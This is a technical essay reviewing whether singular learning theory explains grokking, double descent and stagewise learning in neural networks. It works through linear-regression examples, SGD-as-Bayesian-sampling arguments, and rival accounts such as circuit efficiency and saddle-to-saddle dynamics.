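The full-rank condition matters because if two inputs are always equal, only the sum of their coefficients affects the predictions, and the model is singular. Limiting a linear model's rank can also make it singular. In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao gives λ = r/2 for regression of rank r.

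### Why the test error peaks

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, and the first training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 1. Many linear rules fit this example. Gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients, y = x₁. For the test input (0, 1), this rule predicts 0 instead of 1.

The second example is (1, 0.1). Its correct answer is 1.1, but noise of 0.3 raises the recorded answer to 1.4. Only y = x₁ + 4x₂ fits both examples, and its error on the test input is 3. If the third example is (0, 1), again with noise of 0.3, no rule fits all three exactly, and the least-squares fit has an error of about 0.3 on the test input. The second example therefore makes the prediction worse, and the third makes it better.

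The second example increased the error because it barely differed from the first. It was the only example with information about x₂, but its x₂ value was just 0.1, so the fit multiplied the noise by ten.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, give the general formula. Put the training inputs in a matrix X with one row per example. Its singular values sᵣ measure how much the training inputs vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions vᵣ. The error that training noise causes on a test input x is

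Σᵣ (1/sᵣ) · (x·vᵣ) · (uᵣ·e).

Here e lists the part of each training answer that the best linear rule would miss, and uᵣ picks out the part of e that is wrongly fitted as an effect of direction vᵣ. When n is below d, directions that the training inputs don't cover at all add further error.

Test error peaks only when the training inputs vary very little in some direction, errors in the training answers line up with that direction, and test inputs vary a lot along it. In the example, the training inputs vary by 0.1 in that direction, the noise is 0.3, and the test input is (0, 1). But the fit to two examples makes no error on the test input (1, 0).

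Small singular values are most likely near n = d. With d = 1,000 independent inputs of variance 1, a typical example has a length of about 32. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* estimates that the part of a new example outside the directions already covered has a length of about √(d − n), which is 22 after 500 examples but only 1 after 999. The data therefore contain very little information about the last few directions until more examples are added.

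The same paper gives approximate formulas for the resulting error. If the true coefficients have a combined length of 1, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is

(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n) when n < d, and σ²d/(n − d) when n > d.

With d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, this error reaches a low of 0.19 at 900 examples, is five times as high at 990, and diverges at 1,000.

The learning coefficient λ is 500 throughout. For large n, the second formula, converted to log loss, approaches λ/n, as SLT requires. But at 1,010 examples, n is too small for that result to apply, and the excess log loss is about 50, roughly a hundred times λ/n.

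Schaeffer and colleagues also tested their explanation by removing one factor at a time. They discarded the small singular values, restricted the test inputs to directions the training inputs covered well, or replaced the answers with ones a linear rule could match exactly. Each change removed the peak in synthetic data and in real data on life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes. No comparable intervention supports an SLT account of double descent.

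The peak also depends on the fitting method. The formula in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* implies that the best ridge penalty would reduce the excess error at 1,000 examples to about 0.095 without changing the model or its λ. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) mentions earlier experiments in which linear support vector machines, which use a different rule to fit a boundary between classes, improved steadily with more data. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) notes that a Bayesian learner with the right prior also has no peak on average.

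This explanation may extend to a singular model. Henighan and colleagues saw a bump in their autoencoder even though its data had no label noise. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the errors in e can be any that the best available model can't avoid, random or not, such as those caused by squeezing thousands of features into two dimensions. They did not test this on the autoencoder.

### Why generalisation can lag behind

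In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear model by gradient descent to copy another linear model with random coefficients. The target outputs contained no noise, and a prediction counted as correct if its squared error was below a small tolerance. With enough training examples relative to the number of input variables, the model always generalised eventually, but its test accuracy could reach 95 per cent long after its training accuracy did.

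The delay arises because gradient descent corrects the error in each direction at a rate proportional to ν, the variance of the training inputs along that direction. The training loss also weights the remaining error in each direction by ν, whereas the test loss weights all directions equally. The model therefore learns directions with a small ν slowly, and the remaining error in them adds little to the training loss.

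Suppose two directions have ν = 1 and ν = 0.01, and each starts with a squared error of 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, the training loss falls below 0.02 after about 115 steps, while the test loss takes about 9,800. The dynamics don't change at either point. Levi and colleagues conclude that the sudden rise in accuracy is an artefact of the threshold and doesn't reflect a transition from memorising to understanding.

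For n > d and a strict tolerance, they derive an approximate delay of

log(1/(1 − √(d/n))) / (2η(1 − √(d/n))²) steps,

where η is the learning rate. The delay is shortest when examples far outnumber inputs, and it grows without limit as n falls towards d. Below d, some directions have ν = 0, so the model never learns them and never generalises fully, unless weight decay shrinks its initial errors there.

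Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking occurs in this last case, with more coefficients than examples and a small weight decay. Training quickly fits the coefficients in the directions the data cover. In the other directions, the random starting values stay almost unchanged and cause errors on new examples until weight decay removes them. With 1,000 features, 100 examples, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, their bounds imply that the model fits its training data within about 1,500 steps but needs at least 12,000 to generalise. Halving the weight decay doubles the minimum number of steps to generalise without changing the bound for fitting the training data.

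In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced grokking with two training points and the four features x, x², x³ and sin(100x). Only x mattered, and they started the model with almost no weight on it and large weights on the others. The model classified its training points correctly after about 20 passes through the data, but took around 2,000 to do about as well on new points. It grokked only with weight decay and a very particular starting point.

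They also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict by assuming that similar inputs have similar outputs. Training adjusted two settings, which control how quickly similarity fades with distance and how large the outputs are. In a regression on a sine wave, the model grokked only when it started with settings that fitted the data well but were needlessly complex.

This experiment is a less clean control than linear regression because the loss had several distinct regions and training minimised the negative log marginal likelihood, which is a free energy. The experiment therefore supports the broad idea that a trade-off between fit and complexity can produce grokking. But the complexity penalty was part of the training objective and did not come from a learning coefficient.

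Miller and colleagues used only neural networks to measure how the delay depends on dimension. They added between 10 and 40 irrelevant random bits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks, and the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits.

### A common cause in linear regression

The directions that cause the double descent peak also cause the longest grokking delays, because ν is sᵣ²/n. The table shows the results of the formulas above for a model with 1,000 inputs. The errors are calculated with noise of 0.1 in the answers, and the delays with no noise, no weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01.

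| Examples n | Excess test error after training | Delay before generalising (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | Never generalises fully |
| 900 | 0.19 | Never generalises fully |
| 990 | 1.00 | Never generalises fully |
| 1,010 | 1.00 | About 11 million |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | About 71,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | About 720 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | About 41 |

On Myrvold's account, this kind of link counts in a theory's favour, because someone who knows only where the error peaks can work out how many examples will make the delay longest. Both effects also follow from the same premises about the data matrix, without an extra assumption for either. No one has yet used SLT to link grokking and double descent in this way.

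*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) found a similar threshold in logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes. The model eventually generalised perfectly with more than two examples per input dimension, and overfitted permanently with fewer. Just above this threshold, it could follow the overfitting solution for an arbitrarily long time before generalising. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near an interpolation threshold. However, the best parameters in their problem are infinitely large, so there is no minimum at which to define λ, and the problem isn't a clean test of SLT.

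### What the linear cases rule out

Linear regression is regular and shows both grokking and double descent, so neither effect requires singularities, differences in λ or competition between phases. This refutes the claim that competing phases cause every case of either effect, but not the claim for neural networks, where competing phases could still be a cause.

There is some evidence that the linear mechanism also works in singular networks. Levi and colleagues extended their calculation to two-layer linear networks, which are singular because only the product of the layers affects the output. For wide networks, they predicted the same curves as for the one-layer model, but with a rescaled error and a slower learning rate, and experiments matched these predictions. Xu and colleagues trained both layers of a ReLU network on a target that was always zero, and the grokking delay varied with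 weight decay and sample size much as it does in ridge regression. These tasks required little feature learning, though, so the results may not apply to networks that grok modular addition.

A proponent of SLT could reply that the word "grokking" covers several phenomena. A linear model can't learn trigonometric features, and its accuracy jumps only because of a threshold. The LLC estimate should also behave differently. In linear regression, the curvature of the training loss depends only on the inputs, so it stays fixed during training. Without weight decay, the estimate would rise as the coefficients approached their best values and then level off, whereas it fell in the networks that Cullen and colleagues trained on modular addition.

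This is a reasonable reply, but it narrows the unifying claim to certain kinds of grokking. Proponents would need a way to identify those kinds before measuring the LLC, for example by whether the network learns new features. If they counted only cases with a falling LLC as genuine grokking, no case could contradict the claim.

The reply is harder to make for double descent, because in neural networks, as in linear models, test error peaks where the model can only just fit its training data, label noise makes the peak larger, and regularisation can remove it. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that double descent is not specific to neural networks and reproduces it in a linear model with random features.

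When d exceeds n, the training loss of linear regression is flat in d − n directions, so one could also reply that the model is singular in practice. *Double Descent* (2024) likewise treats this regime as a problem of estimating parameters that the data can't identify. But moving along these flat directions changes the predictions for new inputs, unlike moving along the free directions of a singular model.

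Treating the training set as the whole population would make the model singular when there are fewer examples than inputs, but λ still could not explain why training moves from memorising to generalising solutions. With 1,000 inputs and 100 examples in general position, λ would be 50 at every set of coefficients that fits the data, so both kinds of solution would have the same λ. When there are more examples than inputs, the model would not be singular even on this view, because the training loss has no flat directions. Yet at 1,010 examples the error is still near its peak and the grokking delay is very long.

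### Whether linear models learn in stages

Linear regression learns high-variance directions faster than low-variance ones, so its progress can look stagewise. In the example with ν = 1 and ν = 0.01, the test loss drops from 2 to about 1 in the first 100 steps, and most of the remaining loss disappears over several thousand steps. On a logarithmic time axis, this looks like two drops with a plateau between them, even though the model learns both directions from the first step. Its loss has only one critical point, so it cannot undergo a dynamical transition from one critical point to another.

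Deep linear networks also compute only linear functions, but they are singular, as *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) notes, and their saddle points cause real plateaus. The smallest example is the model y = abx. Near a = b = 0, changing either parameter alone barely affects the predictions, so training that starts there is very slow at first, even if the true value of ab is 1. The same function written as y = cx has no such plateau. Redundant parameters therefore affect how this model learns, but the delay comes from the vanishing gradient at the saddle, not from a difference in learning coefficients.

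## Whether results about Bayesian posteriors apply to gradient descent

The plateau in y = abx comes from the dynamics of gradient descent, whereas Watanabe's theorems describe how a Bayesian posterior behaves as the number of training examples, n, grows. The theorems therefore don't directly describe changes over training steps, such as grokking and stagewise development.

Murfet suggests on the AXRP podcast that if the posterior changes abruptly as the number of examples grows, SGD might do something similar as it processes more examples. He calls this "not a theoretically justified step at this point" and treats it as a prediction to test. The analogy is weakest for grokking, because Cullen and colleagues trained their modular addition networks on the same examples repeatedly, and repeating an example gives a Bayesian learner no new information.

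Even a perfect Bayesian learner might not follow SLT's formulas. Dmitry Vaintrob points out in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the formulas are exact for large enough n, but that their errors at realistic n could be enormous in a network with many parameters. The large-n behavior also depends on whether a singularity is exact. For example, the loss a²b² + 0.0001(a² + b²) has λ = 1, but with far fewer than 10,000 examples, the posterior behaves much as if λ were 1/2.

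### SGD as an approximate sampler

The best-known link between Bayesian inference and gradient descent comes from *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017). SGD with a constant learning rate moves toward a minimum and then fluctuates around it, because each small batch gives a slightly different gradient. If the learning rate is right, the distribution of the parameters during these fluctuations can resemble a posterior.

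Their derivation assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is the same throughout the region, and that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion. It also assumes that the loss is a bowl that curves upwards in every direction. With one parameter, the jitter then has variance

ηC / (2Sh),

where η is the learning rate, S the batch size, C the variance of the gradient from a single example, and h the curvature. The posterior has variance 1/(nh), so the two agree when η = 2S/(nC). With 1,000 examples, batches of 20 and C = 1, the right learning rate is 0.04.

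With several parameters, the jitter can differ from the posterior even in a bowl. Near the best fit of a correct model trained on log loss, C equals h, so the jitter has variance η/(2S) in every direction, while the posterior is wider where the curvature is lower. At a learning rate of 0.04, both have variance 0.001 in a direction with h = 1, but in a direction with h = 0.01, the jitter still has variance 0.001 and the posterior has 0.1. A separate step size for each direction can correct this, but ordinary SGD uses the same one for all of them.

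The main obstacle to applying Mandt and colleagues' result to SLT is its assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped near the minimum, which excludes singular minima. The result also covers only the neighbourhood of one minimum, and Mandt and colleagues write that it is hard to say anything general about the earlier search phase.

*Math for AI safety* mentions that Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. That makes the resemblance between gradient descent and Bayesian inference less of a coincidence, but the approximations may discard the volume effects that λ measures.

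### Extending the result to singular minima

Hennick and De Baerdemacker replace the bowl with a model of SGD as diffusion through a porous material whose geometry depends on the LLC. From this they derive their result that SGD's local steady state is a tempered posterior, where the tempering adjusts for how easily SGD can reach each region. The derivation needs the LLC to be nearly constant within a region, which they say is usual away from phase transitions. The published version's abstract adds "if it exists" to its mention of a steady state.

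They tested this by training many identical small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and an approximate posterior sampler ended up in each. Before the adjustment, SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After it, the two distributions almost matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero is a perfect match). However, they chose the adjustment's length scale by checking which values fitted the SGD results, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

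They also tracked how far the weights of six larger networks moved during training. According to their theory, the distance grows with time t as

t^(d/2λ),

where d, the spectral dimension, measures how fast SGD spreads through the available space. The fits were excellent, with r² of at least 0.98. But they estimated d from the same curves, so if they had used a λ twice as large, d would have doubled and the fit would have been identical. Their prediction that d never exceeds λ then requires only that the distance grow no faster than √t, as in ordinary random motion. A strong correlation between the average LLC and the distance moved, across networks trained on handwritten digits, is better evidence that the LLC matters.

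Under the assumptions of one theorem, the time SGD takes to pass through a small region is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the region's LLC and ε is an error tolerance. If ε is 0.01 and all else is equal, SGD stays 100 times longer in a region whose LLC is lower by 1. SGD should therefore leave a memorising solution with a high LLC quickly, so the theorem does not explain a long grokking delay.

### How noise moves a network along a valley

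Where many solutions have the same loss, the average gradient doesn't favour any of them, but noise can still move the network among them. Suppose the model abx is fitted to a y that is pure noise, unrelated to x. Every point on the a-axis, where b is zero, minimises the average loss. Noise in the examples keeps moving b away from zero, and whenever b isn't zero, the average gradient step shrinks a. If x and the noise have mean square 1, and each batch is a single example, a shrinks by a fraction of about η²/2 per step on average, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, a halves in roughly 14,000 steps.

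SGD thus drifts towards the crossing at the origin, which is the most singular point. The LLC can't be causing this drift, although the drift appears to support SLT. The LLC is 1/2 at every point on the axis, including the origin, where only the multiplicity is higher. The curvature across the axis is proportional to a², so it does change along the axis.

*Learning the identity* (2026) gives an even clearer case. Two weights, u and v, must multiply to 1, so the perfect solutions form a hyperbola. SGD drifts along it and settles at u = v = 1 or u = v = −1, depending on where it started. Gradient noise increases with u² + 1/u², which is lowest at these two points, where it equals 2, compared with 4.25 at u = 2. Every point on the hyperbola has the same loss and an LLC of 1/2, so the LLC can't explain why SGD consistently settles at these two.

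More generally, a smooth relabelling of the parameters leaves the LLC unchanged but can change the speed of gradient descent. With the loss w²/2 and a learning rate of 0.01, w takes 69 steps to halve. If we write w as 10u and train u at the same learning rate, w reaches zero in one step. The LLC is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine the speed of gradient descent on its own.

Degeneracy can also stop SGD from reaching the solution where the posterior concentrates. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a 2024 post, reports simulations with one or two parameters. In one, the loss rose quadratically on either side of a valley of perfect solutions, and SGD zigzagged along the valley to its most degenerate point. In another, the valley was degenerate in both directions, and SGD stayed where it landed, although no barrier stopped it from moving. The posterior concentrated around the most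 degenerate point in both. SGD got stuck in the second simulation because the gradient noise in these models is proportional to the curvature near a minimum, so it disappears along degenerate directions.

The strongest theoretical result in SLT's favour is in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026), which studies gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction. Consider the loss a⁴b². The loss is zero everywhere on both axes, but the LLC is 1/2 along the a-axis and 1/4 along the b-axis. Along the a-axis, the width of the low-loss valley is proportional to 1/a², so it widens towards the point where the axes cross, and the noise tends to move the parameters that way. The average pull is 2/a, where 2 is the ratio of the two LLCs. Once the parameters reach the b-axis, they stay on it.

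The LLC does appear in Larsson's equation of motion. This partly answers the objection in *my impression of singular learning theory* that nothing seems to attract SGD to singular points as opposed to broad basins. The result also gives a timescale, since halving the learning rate should quadruple the number of steps. But Larsson derived only a candidate for the limiting motion and did not prove convergence. The argument also requires an analytic loss, which rules out ReLU networks, and it doesn't cover the uneven noise of SGD itself.

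Larsson's theory uses the loss on a fixed training set, so it suits grokking better than a theory of growing samples does. If a valley of zero training loss connects the memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower LLC, noise that is equal in all directions could carry the network across without weight decay. SGD's noise might not, because the answers in modular addition are exact. When the network fits every training example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero and the noise vanishes. This would make the drift weakest between memorisation and generalisation, the delay it is supposed to explain.

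Gradient noise can still simplify networks in other settings. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) describes how it attracts SGD to subnetworks in which some neurons vanish or duplicate others. Such networks have redundant weights, so their LLC is probably lower. If so, SGD would lower the LLC for reasons unrelated to a posterior.

### Whether larger regions are easier to find

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse accepts a version of Murfet's argument about volume. He says that training with SGD is, to a first approximation, like picking at random from the parameter settings that fit the training data. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also cite 2020 experiments by Mingard and colleagues that found a relationship between SGD and Bayesian sampling.

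But a region with a low LLC isn't necessarily large. A reply in the comments on Skalse's post *my criticism of singular learning theory* explains that a region's overall volume affects only the constant term of the free energy. Suppose that at tolerance ε a simple region has volume ε and a complex one has volume 1,000ε². The complex region is ten times larger at a tolerance of 0.01 but ten times smaller at 0.0001. A random search that stopped at a loss of 0.01 would therefore usually find the complex solution.

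In the same thread, another commenter argues that the gap between SGD and sampling from the posterior matters more than many people realise, because networks that can generalise on modular addition sometimes memorise instead. Skalse replies that the memorising solution also has some posterior weight, so a sampler would sometimes find it too. He asks whether SGD finds it much more or less often than the posterior predicts.

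*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) suggests that grokking resembles the slow relaxation of a glass. Zhang, Shang and colleagues sampled the parameter space of transformers on three modular arithmetic tasks and measured how much of it each combination of training loss and test accuracy occupied. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises the results as showing that generalising states occupy far more space than memorising ones, but that the usual optimiser, AdamW, stays among poorly generalising states for a long time. Sampling states in proportion to the space they occupy would therefore seldom produce memorisation, whereas a network that groks memorises before it generalises.

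Zhang and colleagues compare memorisation to a liquid cooling so fast that it becomes glass instead of settling into a more stable state. They found no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising, so the network doesn't have to pass through a small volume of parameter space to get from one to the other. Their results support the idea that generalising solutions occupy more volume than memorising ones, but also show that the network can be far from a posterior sample for most of training.

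### Barriers, optimisers and starting points

A barrier in the loss can also delay learning. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) trained a three-layer linear network with 170 weights on data with two features. A penalty on large weights created solutions that were stable but incomplete. From a random start, the network learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. When it started from a solution with only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes and then abruptly learned the other. From a solution with neither, it took more than 10,000 passes.

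The logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate, with an R² of 0.991, although the experiments varied only the learning rate. Lakkapragada's attempt to predict the grokking delay lacked this law for escape over a barrier. In a version with 25 training examples, test error stayed high for about 1,500 passes and then fell sharply.

The experiment shows that a delay can depend on the starting point and the amount of noise, neither of which appears in the free energy formula. It is less convincing as an account of ordinary grokking, because Ersoy and Wiesner had to deliberately put the network in the trap. The escape also doesn't fit SLT's account of grokking, because the network learns an additional feature and lowers its training loss. That looks like a type A transition, whereas SLT's proponents describe grokking as type B.

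The choice of optimiser also matters. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with L-BFGS, a method that uses estimates of curvature to choose its steps. SGD's solutions had lower barriers between them and lay closer together, while L-BFGS could reach much lower training loss if allowed to overfit. A posterior depends only on the model, the prior and the data, so it can't account for differences between optimisers.

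The LLC can vary with the optimiser. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), networks trained with SGD and AdamW had the same degree of degeneracy along one direction, but their LLC estimates for a whole block of weights differed thirtyfold. But the SGD network was trained without weight decay, so the optimiser may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Skalse's criticism and the replies

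Skalse's main objection would apply even if SGD sampled perfectly from the Bayesian posterior. He argues that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, because a low LLC need not mean a simple function. The functions a learner favours depend on its prior and its parameter-function map, the rule that turns parameters into a function. SLT's theorems hold for almost any map, including ones that favour implausible functions.

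Skalse's example is a model of polynomials with 15 parameters. One parameter gives the constant term, a product of two gives the coefficient of x, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse says that x⁴ has a lower learning coefficient (λ) than the constant function 1, although the constant is intuitively simpler. The example doesn't work as stated. Whichever function is true, the data fix five coefficients, and each adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5/2 for both. The multiplicity is higher for the constant, which slightly favours it. But the model y = a³ + cx⁴ supports his point. Its λ is 1 if the true function is the constant 1 and 2/3 if it is x⁴, because a³ hardly changes when a moves slightly from zero.

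Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replies in the comments that λ depends on the map, so SLT does take the map into account. That is correct, so drawing conclusions about simplicity requires first working out λ for the network in question. Another reply is that simpler functions do tend to have more degeneracy in neural networks. Skalse agrees that this is probably true, but says it is an additional assumption, not a result of the theory.

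Murfet concedes much of the criticism. He thinks SLT comes close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, apart from issues such as the gap between the posterior and SGD, but is far from explaining why neural networks do so on natural data. He also accepts that some introductory posts gave readers the wrong impression. He sees SLT's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

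Despite his critical title, Skalse writes that he would not be surprised if SLT gave a good account of double descent or grokking. His objection is still relevant to the grokking account, because the theorems don't guarantee that the generalising solution has the lower LLC.

### What a unifying claim can borrow

The theorems rank solutions for a Bayesian learner with enough data. Researchers can use this ranking as a guide to what SGD might do. *Patterning* (2026), for example, motivates training experiments by noting that the posterior gives more probability to solutions with a lower LLC when loss is equal. The experiments then have to show that SGD also tends to reach those solutions.

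Applying these results to training also requires specifying what corresponds to the sample size n during a run, whether the optimiser can get from one solution to the other, and how long that takes. The answers may differ between phenomena: noise could move one network along a valley in the loss landscape and another over a barrier, while weight decay could move a third downhill.

Larsson's result suggests a way to test whether degeneracy itself can drive grokking. An experimenter could take a network with smooth activations that has memorised its training questions, switch off weight decay, and continue training with equal noise in every direction. Degeneracy would be a plausible cause if the network generalised, its LLC fell, and halving the learning rate quadrupled the delay before generalisation. Repeating the run with ordinary SGD noise would then help test whether the same cause operates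 in normal training.

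## Other theories that cover more than one of the phenomena

Most alternatives to SLT model the training process directly, so they can include the starting weights and the optimiser, which the free energy formula omits. None of the main alternatives covers grokking, double descent and stagewise learning together, but several explain timing that SLT does not.

### Patterns learned at different speeds

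Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, treat a network as a collection of patterns, or ways of answering, that it learns at different speeds. The share of training examples that pattern i gets right follows an S-shaped curve,

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ))),

where γ is the highest share it reaches, α is its speed, and b is the time when it is halfway there. Each pattern also has a fixed success rate on test examples. A quick heuristic generalises well, an overfitting pattern that arrives next generalises badly, and a slow pattern generalises well. If several patterns fit an example, the model averages their success rates, except that the slow pattern overrides the others.

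Suppose the heuristic fits 60 per cent of examples, the overfitting pattern fits all of them, and the slow pattern fits 70 per cent. The heuristic and the slow pattern always work on test examples, and the overfitting pattern never does. Test accuracy then shows double descent over training time, rising to 60 per cent, falling to 30 and recovering to 79. If the heuristic fits nothing and the slow pattern fits everything, the result is grokking, with test accuracy staying at zero until the model learns the slow pattern.

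These curves are weak evidence, because three patterns with four adjustable numbers each could match almost any curve. Better evidence comes from a prediction by Davies and colleagues. They conjectured that patterns develop with model size much as they do with training time, so grokking should also appear as networks get larger. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97. Networks just wide enough to fit the training data failed the test questions, while much wider ones answered them correctly.

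Some experiments also changed the learning speeds directly. Davies and colleagues report that Heckel and Yilmaz eliminated double descent over training time by adjusting the learning rates of different layers so that the layers learned at the same pace. Liu and colleagues made a small network generalise sooner by giving its embedding layer a higher learning rate than the layers after it. Weight decay fits the theory less well, because it speeds up grokking but, in studies of double descent, can stop networks from learning slow patterns at all.

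Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, compared how fast a network's final layer, which reads out the answer, learns with how fast the layers that build its internal representation learn. Before grokking, the final layer adapted to the training examples faster than the representation improved. In their example of double descent over training time, the representation got worse while test accuracy fell, and wrong labels increasingly drove the final layer as accuracy recovered. The same measurements therefore apply to both phenomena, but they show a different process in each, which counts against a single mechanism.

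### Memorising and generalising circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why training should eventually favour a general solution. A circuit here is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers. A network that already fits its training data can still lower its loss by raising the right answer's score, but this usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore favours the more efficient circuit, the one that produces higher scores from weights of the same total size. A network groks if its generalising circuit is more efficient than its memorising circuit but is learned more slowly.

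As the training set grows, the memorising circuit becomes less efficient and the generalising one does not, so at some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if training continued on fewer examples than this, a reversal they named "ungrokking". They also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the critical size. Experiments on modular addition and other tasks confirmed both predictions. In at least 6 of 200 runs near the critical size, networks generalised late and only partly, which the theory had allowed but did not require.

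The theory's main failure is in explaining grokking without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network without regularisation, and it grokked addition modulo 23 even though its weights grew. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may have a built-in preference that acts like weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also calls the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation unclear.

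The theory also doesn't explain why the generalising circuit is slow. In a simulation by Varma and colleagues, each circuit's strength is the product of two numbers, and they slow the generalising circuit by starting its two numbers closer to zero. The delay therefore comes from the same kind of plateau as in the model y = abx.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extend the explanation based on competing circuits to networks of different sizes. In their experiments on addition modulo 113, larger networks could memorise more examples but needed fewer to grok. A transformer of width 64 generalised almost perfectly with 3,000 training examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. The curves for memorising capacity and critical dataset size (the number of examples needed to grok) cross when plotted against width.

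With fewer examples than at the crossing, widening the network produces double descent. The narrowest networks can't memorise everything, so they learn part of the rule to reduce their loss. Wider ones memorise the whole training set, and the widest grok. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy rose with width, dropped to zero between widths of 24 and 40, and then partly recovered. With 4,000 or more examples, there was no dip.

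Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule to learn would deepen the dip. With 3,000 examples, ordinary addition produced a shallow dip, while accuracy on (a + b)² modulo 113 was zero at width 24. This was a real test, although they measured both curves instead of deriving them and used only algorithmic tasks.

Their framework doesn't produce double descent as the sample grows. At any fixed width, a network purely memorises only when the number of examples is below both curves, so adding examples can move it out of pure memorisation but never into it.

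### From one saddle to the next

The leading alternative account of stagewise learning is saddle-to-saddle dynamics. It explains each plateau as a period when training moves slowly near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in at least one direction.

Take a two-layer linear network that has to learn two independent relations between inputs and outputs, called modes, with strengths (singular values) of 3 and 1. If the layers start with small, matching weights, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* gives the equation for the learned strength w of a mode whose true strength is s:

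dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to w. The solution is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at

t = log(s/w₀ − 1) / (2s),

where w₀ is the starting strength. With w₀ = 0.000001, the network has half-learned the stronger mode at t = 2.5 and the weaker one at t = 6.9. The loss, ½Σ(s − w)², drops from 5 to about 0.5, stays near there for about three units of time, and then drops to zero. With w₀ = 0.001, the two times are 1.3 and 3.5. In the paper's experiments, noise from small batches slowed learning but didn't change the order of the modes.

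Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended this account to ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. They proved that if the gradient of the loss is zero at some solution of a narrow network, a wider network can implement the same solution at a point where its gradient is also zero, for example by leaving the extra units at zero. Training can then follow paths on which the wide network behaves like a narrow one, and start using one or a few more units at a time. In this account, a simple solution is one that needs few neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads.

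The stages have different causes in different networks. In linear networks, stronger modes grow faster. In a simplified form of attention, the head that starts with the largest weights outgrows the rest. For example, if each head grows according to dv/dt = v², a head that starts at 0.008 has only reached 0.04 when one that starts at 0.010 reaches 1.

Zhang and colleagues used this difference to make two predictions, which simulations confirmed. Giving all modes the same strength should remove every plateau after the first in linear networks, but not in attention. Adding heads should shorten the plateaus in attention, because more heads leave smaller gaps between their starting values, while adding units to linear networks should have little effect.

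Other extensions cover only part of training. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved that the optimal escape direction from the saddle at zero is biased towards low-rank weights in the deeper layers. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds that, in a small attention model, the weights that control attention stay near zero during the first stage because they have no first-order effect on the loss there. This could help explain why Hoogland and colleagues' language model learned which tokens follow which before it formed an induction circuit, although their transformer was much more complicated.

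The account fails for networks with large random starting weights, which generally don't learn in these stages, and probably for networks with tanh units. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that proving saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run is an open problem, especially in deeper networks. The account also doesn't explain the stages in which the transformers' loss and LLC fell together, because each new saddle should involve more units, not fewer.

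### From lazy to rich training

Large starting weights can remove stages and cause grokking. Kumar and colleagues explain the grokking as a move from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, a network hardly changes its initial features and learns only how to combine them, much like a linear model, while in rich training it learns new ones. A network groks if its initial features are good enough to fit the training data but not to generalise, and it learns better ones late.

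In their main example, the answer is the square of a hidden combination of D inputs. A model with fixed features needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn this, where ε measures how well the features suit the task, while a network that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to D. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the fixed-feature model would need about 10,000 examples. If there are somewhat fewer than that, the network can generalise only by learning features.

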